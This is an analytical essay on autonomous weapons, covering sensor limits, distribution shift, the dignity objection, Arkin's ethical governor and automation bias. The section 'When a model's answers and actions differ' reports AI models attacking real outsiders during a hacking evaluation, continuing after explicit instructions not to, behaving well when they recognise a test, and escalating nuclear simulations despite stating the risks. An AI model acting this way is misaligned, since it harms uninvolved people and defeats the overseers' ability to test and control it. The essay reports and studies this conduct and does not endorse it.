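Weight, battery life and price keep a drone's computer small. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a board of the kind drone builders use, has 8 gigabytes of memory and draws between 7 and 25 watts. The smallest version of YOLOv8, a popular object detector, has 3.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and fits easily. A language model with 500 billion parameters would need about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than sixty times the board's memory.

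Time is also short. A drone flying at 20 metres a second, with a camera running at 30 frames a second, moves less than a metre between frames. If it had to wait two seconds for a large model's answer, it would travel 40 metres.

A detector's abilities come from its own parameters, which are trained for one task, so it does not improve when a laboratory trains a model that reasons better. Engineers can use a large model to label the training pictures or write some of the code, and this may well produce a better detector, but that detector still cannot reason about what it detects.

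Even among language models, the lighter versions lack much of this ability. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 per cent on the oldest test in the series but 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72 per cent. Anyone judging Haiku by the oldest test alone would badly overestimate it.

Armed forces have so far connected large models mainly to planning. Drinkall lists the American programmes. In Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building a system that drafts operation plans and tests them in automated wargames, with people in the loop. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts covering planning and targeting to Google, xAI and Anthropic (which later fell out with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude). These are decision-support systems. A large model may help to choose better targets,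 but a munition searching for one of those targets still relies on its own detector.

This separation has begun to break down. Wired reported in February 2026 on a demonstration by the American company Scout AI, in which a model with more than 100 billion parameters sent commands to models with about 10 billion parameters aboard a ground vehicle and drones. One of the drones found a truck and blew it up. A 10-billion-parameter model is about three thousand times larger than the small detector described above and can take some context into account. A drone could also send its pictures to a large model on the ground, as long as nobody jams the link.

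The computers on board most small drones cannot reason about what the sensors detect, because of limits on cost, power and weight. All three limits are likely to ease, so anyone who bases a permanent rule on the claim that these machines cannot reason will have to defend that claim again with every new generation of chips.

### Conditions nobody tested

Installing a better model would not establish how well it will perform in war. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a munition misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 independent trials in a row without an error. If the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n error-free trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 trials. Even then, the result would hold only for objects and conditions like those in the trials. Trials held only on dry summer days, for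 example, would provide very little evidence of how the munition performs in fog.

Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use differ from the training data. A detector learns whatever features separate the categories in its training pictures. If the tanks in those pictures are mostly dark shapes on pale sand, the detector may rely heavily on that contrast, which snow or mud can remove. In an example Bloomberg reported in 2024, people at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Project Maven's software. In snow, the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

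Those figures are now out of date, and developers have far more training data. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a single Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected two million hours of video from drones at the front. An archive like this includes a lot of footage of snow, but it is less helpful with things that nobody has filmed yet. When Russian crews began covering their tanks with large metal sheds in 2024, there was hardly any earlier footage of tanks that looked like that.

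An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. It can use decoys that copy the features a sensor responds to, or adversarial inputs that exploit a weakness in the software. For example, a painted pattern can make a detector miss a vehicle that any person would notice.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a trial by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot undetected. The robot's software had learned to detect people from footage of Marines walking around. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

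A human sentry would surely have been suspicious of a walking box, and a large model of 2026 would probably flag it too. Common sense helps against such a trick even if nobody foresaw it, but it does not help against a good copy. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine's wooden replicas of the HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after drones spotted them. Better reasoning would not have revealed that the launchers were made of wood, although another sensor might have.

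These errors would matter less if the weapon could detect when its labels were likely to be wrong, because it could then hold its fire or refer the case to a person. The detector's confidence score is meant to show this, but the same learned calculation produces both the score and the label, so conditions that make the label wrong can also make the score unreliable.

In 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental US Air Force targeting program that had learned to find a single missile on the ground from pictures taken at an oblique angle. When it was given pictures of several missiles taken from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. An officer who trusted that confidence figure would have expected one mistake in ten targets instead of seven or eight.

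Developers can correct such scores by comparing them with results on new pictures, and they have become better at this since 2021. This correction again depends on having pictures from the right conditions.

The software around a model can change its test result, even when the model and the task stay the same. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one request to the next. A test result therefore applies to the complete configuration tested. If an army updates one component of a weapon during a war, the old results may no longer apply, and there may be no time to repeat the tests.

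### When a model's answers and actions differ

A large language model, unlike a detector, can answer questions about its task, but recent experiments suggest that good answers are weak evidence of good behaviour. This would limit an obvious way to test the judgment of a model in charge of a weapon, which is to describe hundreds of attacks and ask it which are lawful.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment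 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the most serious case in a simulation without internet access. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 mostly answered, when asked about the situation, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. In separate runs where they let it carry on with the task, it still kept attacking after sixteen additions in every run observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

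Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of the mismatch in three models.

Judging by their written reasoning, the models in many runs attacked without considering harm to real people at all. Mythos 5 also often concluded on poor grounds that its target was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they have not established this.

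Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these replays. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, its behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it would behave in a war.

Hacking exercises differ greatly from targeting, and these models were pursuing a technical goal under unusual conditions. Simulated nuclear crises are closer to military decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then separately chose an action, which could range from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

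| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% (both by simulated accident) |

The accidents were built into the simulation, which had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen something drastic. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

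The models' announcements matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time. That rate alone is weak evidence about their judgment, because bluffing can be good play. Turns on which a model correctly described a danger and then ignored it are more worrying. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it escalated to threatening a strategic nuclear strike.

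GPT-5.2 was also far more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons in scenarios with a deadline, doing so in every game, compared with 17 per cent of games without one. A tester who had tried only the scenarios without deadlines would have reported that the model was cautious. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

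Twenty-one games is a small sample, no human players took part, and a model playing to win may treat nuclear weapons as game pieces. For a comparison with people, Payne cites older work, from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues put language models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. But the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested were much more recent, and they still showed a gap between answers and actions.

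### What is left of the premise

Human soldiers also face conditions that nobody tested them in, and they too can say the right thing and then do something else. Trabucco and Heller point out that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to assume an unknown vehicle is hostile, and noise, heat and lack of sleep worsen soldiers' judgment. The article concludes that researchers should compare people and machines in one kind of situation at a time, instead of assuming that either is better.

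This is a good reply to anyone who treats human judgment as a safe default, but the problem of evidence remains, because armies have long experience of how tired or frightened soldiers fail and little of how a new model fails. Munitions with the same detector will also tend to make the same mistake, possibly at the same time, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

A defensible version of the premise is that nobody can yet show that a given weapon will make good on-the-spot decisions in conditions its makers did not test, least of all against an enemy trying to deceive it. High scores on reasoning tests and correct answers to legal questions do not show this.

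In this form, the premise barely applies to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open water, because trials can cover most of the situations the gun will face. It applies fully to a munition that searches a town for fighters. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon, and a manufacturer could meet that burden for one weapon in one setting by producing good enough evidence.

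## Does it matter that a machine has no feeling for the lives it takes?

The argument's second premise also says that machines have no sense of what a death means. This is plainly true of the weapons now in service. People disagree about whether large language models might have feelings, but nobody attributes any to the detector on a small drone. It is harder to say why the lack of feeling should matter.

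One answer is that it matters because pity and reluctance to kill sometimes make soldiers hold their fire, so an army that replaces them with machines will kill people who would otherwise have lived. Another is that a killing is wrong in itself if no person or machine deciding on it understands the value of the life taken. Someone who believes this would object to an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

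The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) borrows the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical objections that do not depend on those limits. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) says the fundamental ethical question is whether computer-controlled processes may replace human decisions to use force at all, a question that better sensors would not settle.

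### The moral objection, step by step

In his 2013 report to the United Nations, Heyns asked readers to assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war and would save lives on average. He then asked whether letting them determine whom to kill might still be inherently wrong. The case for saying yes runs roughly as follows:

1. Ending a life is so grave that some person must decide to do it and take responsibility for each life lost.
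2. Taking responsibility in this sense means deliberating about the death, which requires an understanding of what killing and dying are.
3. Machines "lack morality and mortality", so they cannot deliberate in this way.
4. If a machine determines that a particular person will die, nobody has deliberated about that death, and the weapon has treated a human being as an object.

The objection that a machine has no feeling for the lives it takes is called the dignity argument. It covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so it goes further than the law of war, which lets a soldier shoot a sleeping enemy without considering the value of his life. Heyns thought the question of whether such killing is inherently wrong overrode the others, because if it is, no level of technical performance can justify it. In a later essay he wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to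 use force.

The philosopher Peter Asaro compares killing in war with a trial. He argues that a defendant has a right to a judge who considers the evidence, and that a program would not respect that right even if it made fewer mistakes. In his view, the law of war likewise requires attackers to consider the lives at stake, not only to produce a good result. If software becomes better than soldiers at telling civilians from fighters, he wants armies to use it to advise soldiers.

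Asaro's comparison with a trial works better for a strike near a market than for an attack on an isolated trench. A court examines what the defendant did, whereas a soldier may kill an enemy because of his uniform, even if he has done nothing wrong. But the rules on proportionality and precautions do require deliberation about civilians.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser based their objection on soldiers' motives. They imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys every order and law but cannot appreciate any moral reason for doing so, and a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates but kills only lawful targets. Neither breaks a rule, yet most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. The philosophers explain this unease with the principle from just war theory that people who kill in war should act for the right reasons. An autonomous weapon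 acts for no reasons, so using such weapons on a large scale would resemble a policy of recruiting sociopaths.

Some of the unease about the sociopath may simply come from knowing that a real man without a conscience might start murdering civilians once nobody is watching. That is hard to put out of mind even when the example rules it out. A machine with a known, low error rate would not raise the same suspicion.

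Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also make a more modest claim than Heyns. They argue that a weapon's inability to act for the right reasons counts against using it, but they accept that other considerations can outweigh this objection, as when the weapon would reduce expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000.

### Missiles and mines feel nothing either

A bullet has no feeling for the person it hits, and nobody thinks this makes shooting worse than stabbing. Defenders of the moral objection reply that with ordinary weapons a person has already decided to kill. A pilot who fires a missile at a particular aircraft has decided that the people aboard will die, and the missile only carries out that decision. When an officer sends a loitering munition to search for armoured vehicles, neither the officer nor anyone else has decided to kill the crew of the one it finds.

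The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller rejected this reply in his 2023 paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that a person has decided to kill in this case too, namely whoever chose the kinds of target the weapon would attack. He also pointed out that armed forces have long used weapons and tactics without choosing specific victims. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range once a helicopter has fired it in response to a sonar contact. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from the Cold War, listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at any that came within range. Infantry also practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a place where the enemy might be and watching whether anybody moves or shoots back.

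The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic find these comparisons unconvincing. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they answer that the AI weapons that worry critics identify targets from a much broader set of parameters than a torpedo does. They add that a soldier who fires at a suspected position still understands what it means to kill someone, even without knowing who is there.

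The officer who launches the munition understands that too. And the sailors who laid a CAPTOR mine could not know which crew it would kill, or when. If that mine was acceptable, the objection cannot be that nobody chose the victims individually. The remaining difference is how well the person at launch can foresee who will die. There is little doubt about that when a mine responds only to Soviet submarines, but a great deal when a munition searches a town for armed men. This difference matters, but it is one of degree, and it concerns the user's foresight, not the machine's lack of feeling.

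Defenders could instead condemn the older weapons as well. Heyns moved toward this position when he wrote that machines' lack of morality was among the reasons for the ban on landmines. It cannot have been the main reason, because the 1997 treaty bans only mines designed to be set off by people, which had maimed many civilians. The treaty leaves anti-vehicle mines legal, although they also kill without a human decision.

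Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument also has an awkward implication for mines. Suppose engineers built a mine that could tell soldiers from children and exploded only under soldiers. They concede that this mine would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons. They add that its better discrimination would count in its favour. Few people would hesitate long before choosing it over an ordinary mine, so even if the objection is sound, it cannot matter much compared with children's lives.

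Philosophers have struggled to find a version of this objection that applies only to autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued that these weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers as accepted weapons do, and *Robots and Respect* (2016) disputes that distinction. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They propose that soldiers accept the risk of being targeted by other people, who can understand the value of a life, but have never accepted that risk from machines. It is doubtful, however, that conscripts accepted the risk even from people.

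The wishes of the people under attack also give the objection little support. Someone hit by a shell cannot tell whether a person or a program aimed it. Heller also cites philosophers who think some victims might prefer the machine, because it will not kill them out of racial hatred and because they would be spared the anguish of pleading with someone who could show mercy but refuses.

### Arkin's "ethical governor"

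Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued against the instrumental claim. He said that because a machine is never frightened, angry or vengeful, it might follow the law of war better than soldiers do in some missions. He thought a robot would be worth using if it behaved better than soldiers actually do, even if it was imperfect. He had in mind narrow tasks alongside troops, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers.

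His design included a component that he called an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it checks each proposal in three steps:

1. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules for the mission. A single violation leads to a veto.
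2. It checks whether the mission orders actually require force against this target. If they do not, the weapon holds its fire, even though nothing prohibits the attack.
3. It looks for a combination of weapon, aiming point and firing position that keeps the expected civilian harm below a limit, which rises with the importance of the target. If it finds none, it vetoes the attack.

In a simulation, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. The scenario was based on a 2006 case in Afghanistan in which American forces held their fire. Arkin wanted any change to the legal rules to require two-key permission, so that they would be harder to remove.

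The governor can veto an attack only on the basis of what the sensors have recognised. If the detector has labelled an ambulance as a troop carrier, no prohibition on the list applies, and the attack passes the first check. A governor can therefore prevent a deliberate attack on an ambulance much more reliably than a mistaken one. The third step also requires a number for how many civilian deaths a target can justify, and the experts and officers surveyed by Statman and colleagues could not agree on one.

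Arkin designed a substitute for remorse. After each attack, the software would compare the actual damage with its forecast and add any excess to a running total that he called guilt. As the total grew, the robot would lose the use of one weapon after another, until it could no longer fire at all. The robot would feel nothing, but its behaviour would become more cautious after it did harm, as a remorseful soldier's might. Only this effect on behaviour matters for the instrumental claim, but it does nothing to answer the moral claim, because a robot can keep a running total without understanding death.

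### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Arkin based his account of how soldiers behave mainly on a mental health survey that the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General carried out in Iraq in 2006. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, who answered anonymously, and it included questions on battlefield ethics.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
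| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save the life of a comrade | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |

About one in ten admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to admit this as those with low levels, and those who had lost a member of their team were also more likely to admit it. Because a machine feels no anger and has no comrades, these two findings support Arkin's argument best.

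The survey provides much less evidence about killing. Most of the answers concern attitudes, and someone who would not report a friend has not necessarily harmed anyone. The questions about respondents' own conduct covered insults, damaged property and blows, but not unlawful killings. Respondents may also have concealed what they did, even though the survey was anonymous. It sampled combat units during one of the most violent periods of the war, so the results do not describe the American forces as a whole, let alone other armies. The survey shows that human conduct could be better, but it did not compare soldiers with machines, so it cannot show that a robot would behave better.

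### Heller's critique and the reply

Heller extended Arkin's case to almost every objection that appeals to humanity. He argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger under control. He and Trabucco had already argued that real soldiers fall far short of this.

He argues against relying on compassion, partly because it cannot prevent mistakes. A soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter does not know that there is a civilian to spare. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. That figure presumably covers only attacks by American and allied forces, since insurgents in both countries killed civilians on purpose, and his article with Trabucco put the share for Afghanistan at nearly half. He also argues that much modern fighting takes place at a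 distance, where soldiers such as a bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people they attack.

Mercy can also get people killed. Heller retells a Second World War episode in which British soldiers at Anzio in Italy saw a German soldier wandering about, unaware that he was exposed. They frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

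Schwarz and Renic reply that no critic they know of relies on soldiers being good. They argue that it matters that machines are insensitive to vulnerability and have no conception of the value of life, even if soldiers, who do have one, often fail to act on it. People made the law of war for other people, with human weaknesses in mind and on the assumption that whoever applies it understands what is at stake. Schwarz and Renic in turn accuse Heller of idealising machines, because he compares real soldiers with machines that do not exist yet. One of his figures, an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent in recognising weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

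The criticism of the evidence is fair. But the claim that insensitivity matters "even if" soldiers fail could mean that insensitive machines will kill more people, and testing that requires counting soldiers' failures too. It could also mean that insensitivity is wrong regardless of how many people die. That is the moral objection again, and those who make it still have to explain how it applies to torpedoes and mines, which also have no feeling.

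In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) objects that his critics never explain why a machine's lack of any conception of the value of life should lead to more violence. He says his own position is a prediction that could be wrong. He expects machines to outperform soldiers fairly soon in some air and naval combat, but perhaps never at close quarters in a crowded city. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon.

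He is too quick to treat soldiers as beyond improvement, though. In 2011 *The Lancet* published an assessment of ethics training for an American brigade in Iraq. The share of soldiers who admitted damaging property unnecessarily fell from about 14 per cent before the training to 5 per cent after it. These are again self-reports, and soldiers may only have learned what they were supposed to say. But a new weapon should be compared with well-trained soldiers, not with the angriest units of 2006.

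### How much restraint do soldiers show?

The best-known evidence that people are reluctant to kill is unreliable. S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War had fired their weapons in combat. In 1988 another historian, Roger Spiller, found no sign that Marshall had collected the statistics. Heller cites a figure of 90 per cent for the Vietnam War and concludes that nearly nine in ten soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But the figure refers to soldiers who shot at the enemy, and some of them may have aimed to miss.

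Neither number measures how soldiers treat civilians, which is what the instrumental claim is mostly about. The evidence on that is largely individual cases, and the same case can support both sides. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 Vietnamese villagers, depending on the count. Some soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had about a dozen people flown to safety. Most of the soldiers ordered to kill obeyed, but a machine with the same order and no governor would have spared nobody.

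Heller thinks the record favours machines by a wide margin. He cites the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass atrocities and listed twenty places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He infers from this that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

That inference is weak because a massacre leaves bodies for investigators to count, while a soldier who pretends he couldn't find the family he was sent to kill leaves no trace. And where leaders planned the killings, they could have given the same orders to machines. Heller answers that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it has identified as a civilian. An army that wanted to obey the law might well buy such a weapon, but a government planning a massacre would have the rule removed, since it would control both of Arkin's keys.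 Heyns repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

Whether machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers depends heavily on who gives the orders. In an example with invented numbers, soldiers in a mostly law-abiding army kill 20 civilians by mistake and 3 in crimes of their own. Unlawful orders would kill another 10 if everyone obeyed, but soldiers refuse half of them, so 5 more die, for a total of 28. Machines commit no crimes of their own but carry out every order, so they kill those 10 plus however many they kill by mistake. They kill fewer civilians than the soldiers do if their mistakes kill fewer than 18.

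Now suppose the government orders the killing of 1,000 civilians and soldiers refuse a tenth of those orders. The soldiers kill 900 people on orders and 23 in other ways, or 923 in total. Machines that made no mistakes would carry out every order and kill 1,000. Although refusal is rarer in this army than in the other one, it saves 100 lives, while perfect accuracy would save 23.

To settle the instrumental question, researchers would need real values for these quantities, for one type of mission and one kind of army at a time. They would need to know how often soldiers and machines misidentify people when both have the same information. Another critic, the lawyer Marta Bo, says that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and Heller accepts this as a legitimate concern. Researchers would also need to know how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders, how often they spare people they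 could lawfully kill, and what those people do afterwards.

Military archives may already hold some evidence of how often compassion stops soldiers from killing. Drones record video, so an air force could count the strikes that its crews called off even though the rules allowed them, and look into the reasons. Until somebody publishes such figures, confident claims that compassion does or does not save lives in war rest mostly on anecdotes.

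### What a supervisor would have to contribute

If restraint saves lives, a supervisor is useful to the extent that they feel it and can act on it. It is uncertain whether someone watching a screen feels much for the people on it. Heller reports that, in numerous studies, drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat. But close combat is also more dangerous for the soldier, so the difference may be weak evidence of how much either group cares about the victims. He also cites one study in which pilots of manned aircraft had fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators, and another that found no relevant difference between the two groups. A drone crew may watch a man for days before killing him, while the pilot of a fast jet may never see the person they kill.

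Heller illustrates the callousness of remote killing by quoting a man, whom he presents as a drone pilot, who said that killing people was "like squashing an ant". But the speaker was Steven Green, an infantry private who was describing to a reporter in 2006 how he had shot a man at a checkpoint. Green, whom an American court later convicted of raping a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family, evidently had no feeling for his victims even though he was physically close to them.

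Whether a supervisor cares probably depends on distance, but also on what they can see, how much time they have and how many targets they must review. Schwarz and Renic quote a report on Project Maven, according to which a person could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, in a rhythm of "Accept, Accept, Accept". That allows 45 seconds per target, including any check that it is the right one. An operator working at this pace is unlikely to contribute much compassion, and may not catch many errors either.

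The supervisor also needs permission to refuse. If the rules let an operator veto an attack only when the target is misidentified, an operator who recognises an enemy soldier and pities him cannot spare him. An army that wanted to preserve mercy would have to let operators decline lawful attacks without punishment, and accept that some of the enemies they spare will fight again.

The moral objection requires a person to decide afresh about each use of force, so a supervisor on the loop is not enough. If the operator is looking at another screen when the munition reports a vehicle, the crew dies without anyone having decided to kill them. Only a supervisor in the loop meets the requirement, and on a strict reading this supervisor must also consider every person in the vehicle. Asaro adds that the supervisor needs enough time, training and information, because someone who merely confirms targets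 from a list may be no better than an automaton.

This demand would also rule out much ordinary artillery fire if it were an absolute rule, since gunners often do not know who is under their shells. The weaker version that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept is easier to defend. If the lack of a human decision counts against an attack but can be outweighed, a person should decide on each engagement unless this would lose more lives than it saves. A ship's gun that shoots down unmanned missiles needs no such decision, because it kills nobody. The need is greatest for weapons that target individual people, which the ICRC and many governments want to ban outright.

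## How well do human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes?

A veto over an autonomous weapon saves lives only if the person holding it notices the weapon's mistakes. Pilots, sailors and air-defence crews have supervised automatic systems for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how often people notice such mistakes. Much of it concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

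To catch a mistake, a supervisor needs information that does not come from the machine. Someone who sees only a box labeled "tank" on a screen has nothing to check the label against. The supervisor also needs time to think, the authority to refuse without first proving the machine wrong, and few enough other tasks to be able to watch the right screen.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey built a scale around these needs in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), adapting it from research on how people supervise machinery.

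| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
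| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think fast, they suppress doubt, invent intentions for the people they observe, tend to believe what they are told, and ignore missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer takes a quick look around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Stress and time pressure disrupt deliberation, so people fall back on fast thinking.

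At level 1, the person knows the situation around the target at the time of the attack, can react to changes, and can stop the attack quickly. Level 2 can also work, although people in a hurry may take the first target on a ranked list. Sharkey rejects level 3 because experiments have linked it to automation bias. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, which he thinks undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians, and at level 5 there is no supervisor to catch a mistake.

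The line between levels 2 and 3 is thin, since a level 2 system becomes level 3 when its list has only one target. The scale also doesn't account for what the weapon attacks. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles unless the crew objects is at level 4, and few people would want its crew to deliberate about each missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, in which the level the law should require depends on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. That seems a better use of the scale than requiring the same level for all weapons.

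### What the experiments found

The experiment Sharkey cites against level 3 concerned the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy wanted controllers to be able to redirect these missiles in flight when a new target appeared, with up to 128 missiles in one strike. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by the engineers Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test of whether the computer should recommend which missile to send.

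Sixty-four students had about an hour and a half of training. Each then solved two problems on paper, one with an algorithm's recommendation and one without. The recommendation ranked three missiles by how well they suited the target. For half of the students, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

Students decided faster with the computer's recommendation, and they did not slow down when it was wrong. They generally chose correctly when the recommendation was right, but made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong. Overall, they were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it. The designers therefore kept the software that finds which missiles could reach the target, but dropped the ranking.

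The participants were students using a paper mock-up, and they were choosing a missile, not judging whether a target was lawful. Ranked options are also closer to Sharkey's level 2 than to his level 3, so this version of the experiment is poor support for distinguishing the two levels.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges while doing a second task. An automated aid sometimes gave wrong instructions, which participants could have discovered by checking. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed wrong instructions.

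The largest of these experiments had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with parts of the picture hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants were told that the teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Those who received an opinion changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

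People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that people would change their answer on the algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as overconfidence among beginners.

However, changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice could be right. The participants also had little reason to stick to their first answers, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, when tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5.

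In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent in the other group.

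Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, cadets gave in to it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the others 18 per cent, according to a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex and skill at the task. The cadets made these mistakes even though they had only one aircraft on the screen and were not under fire.

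Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That would be a serious problem in the other direction, but the figure probably means much less than it seems to. The 702 participants each had five easy rounds, and four-ninths of those rounds involved an algorithm, which makes 1,560 trials. The study counts 1,592, about the same number, so it seems to include rounds in which a participant had already given the right answer and kept it.

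The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. In the experiment, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, though it would be sensible in real life to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. A manufacturer's unfounded assurance might therefore mislead a careful officer too.

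### The USS Vincennes, 1988

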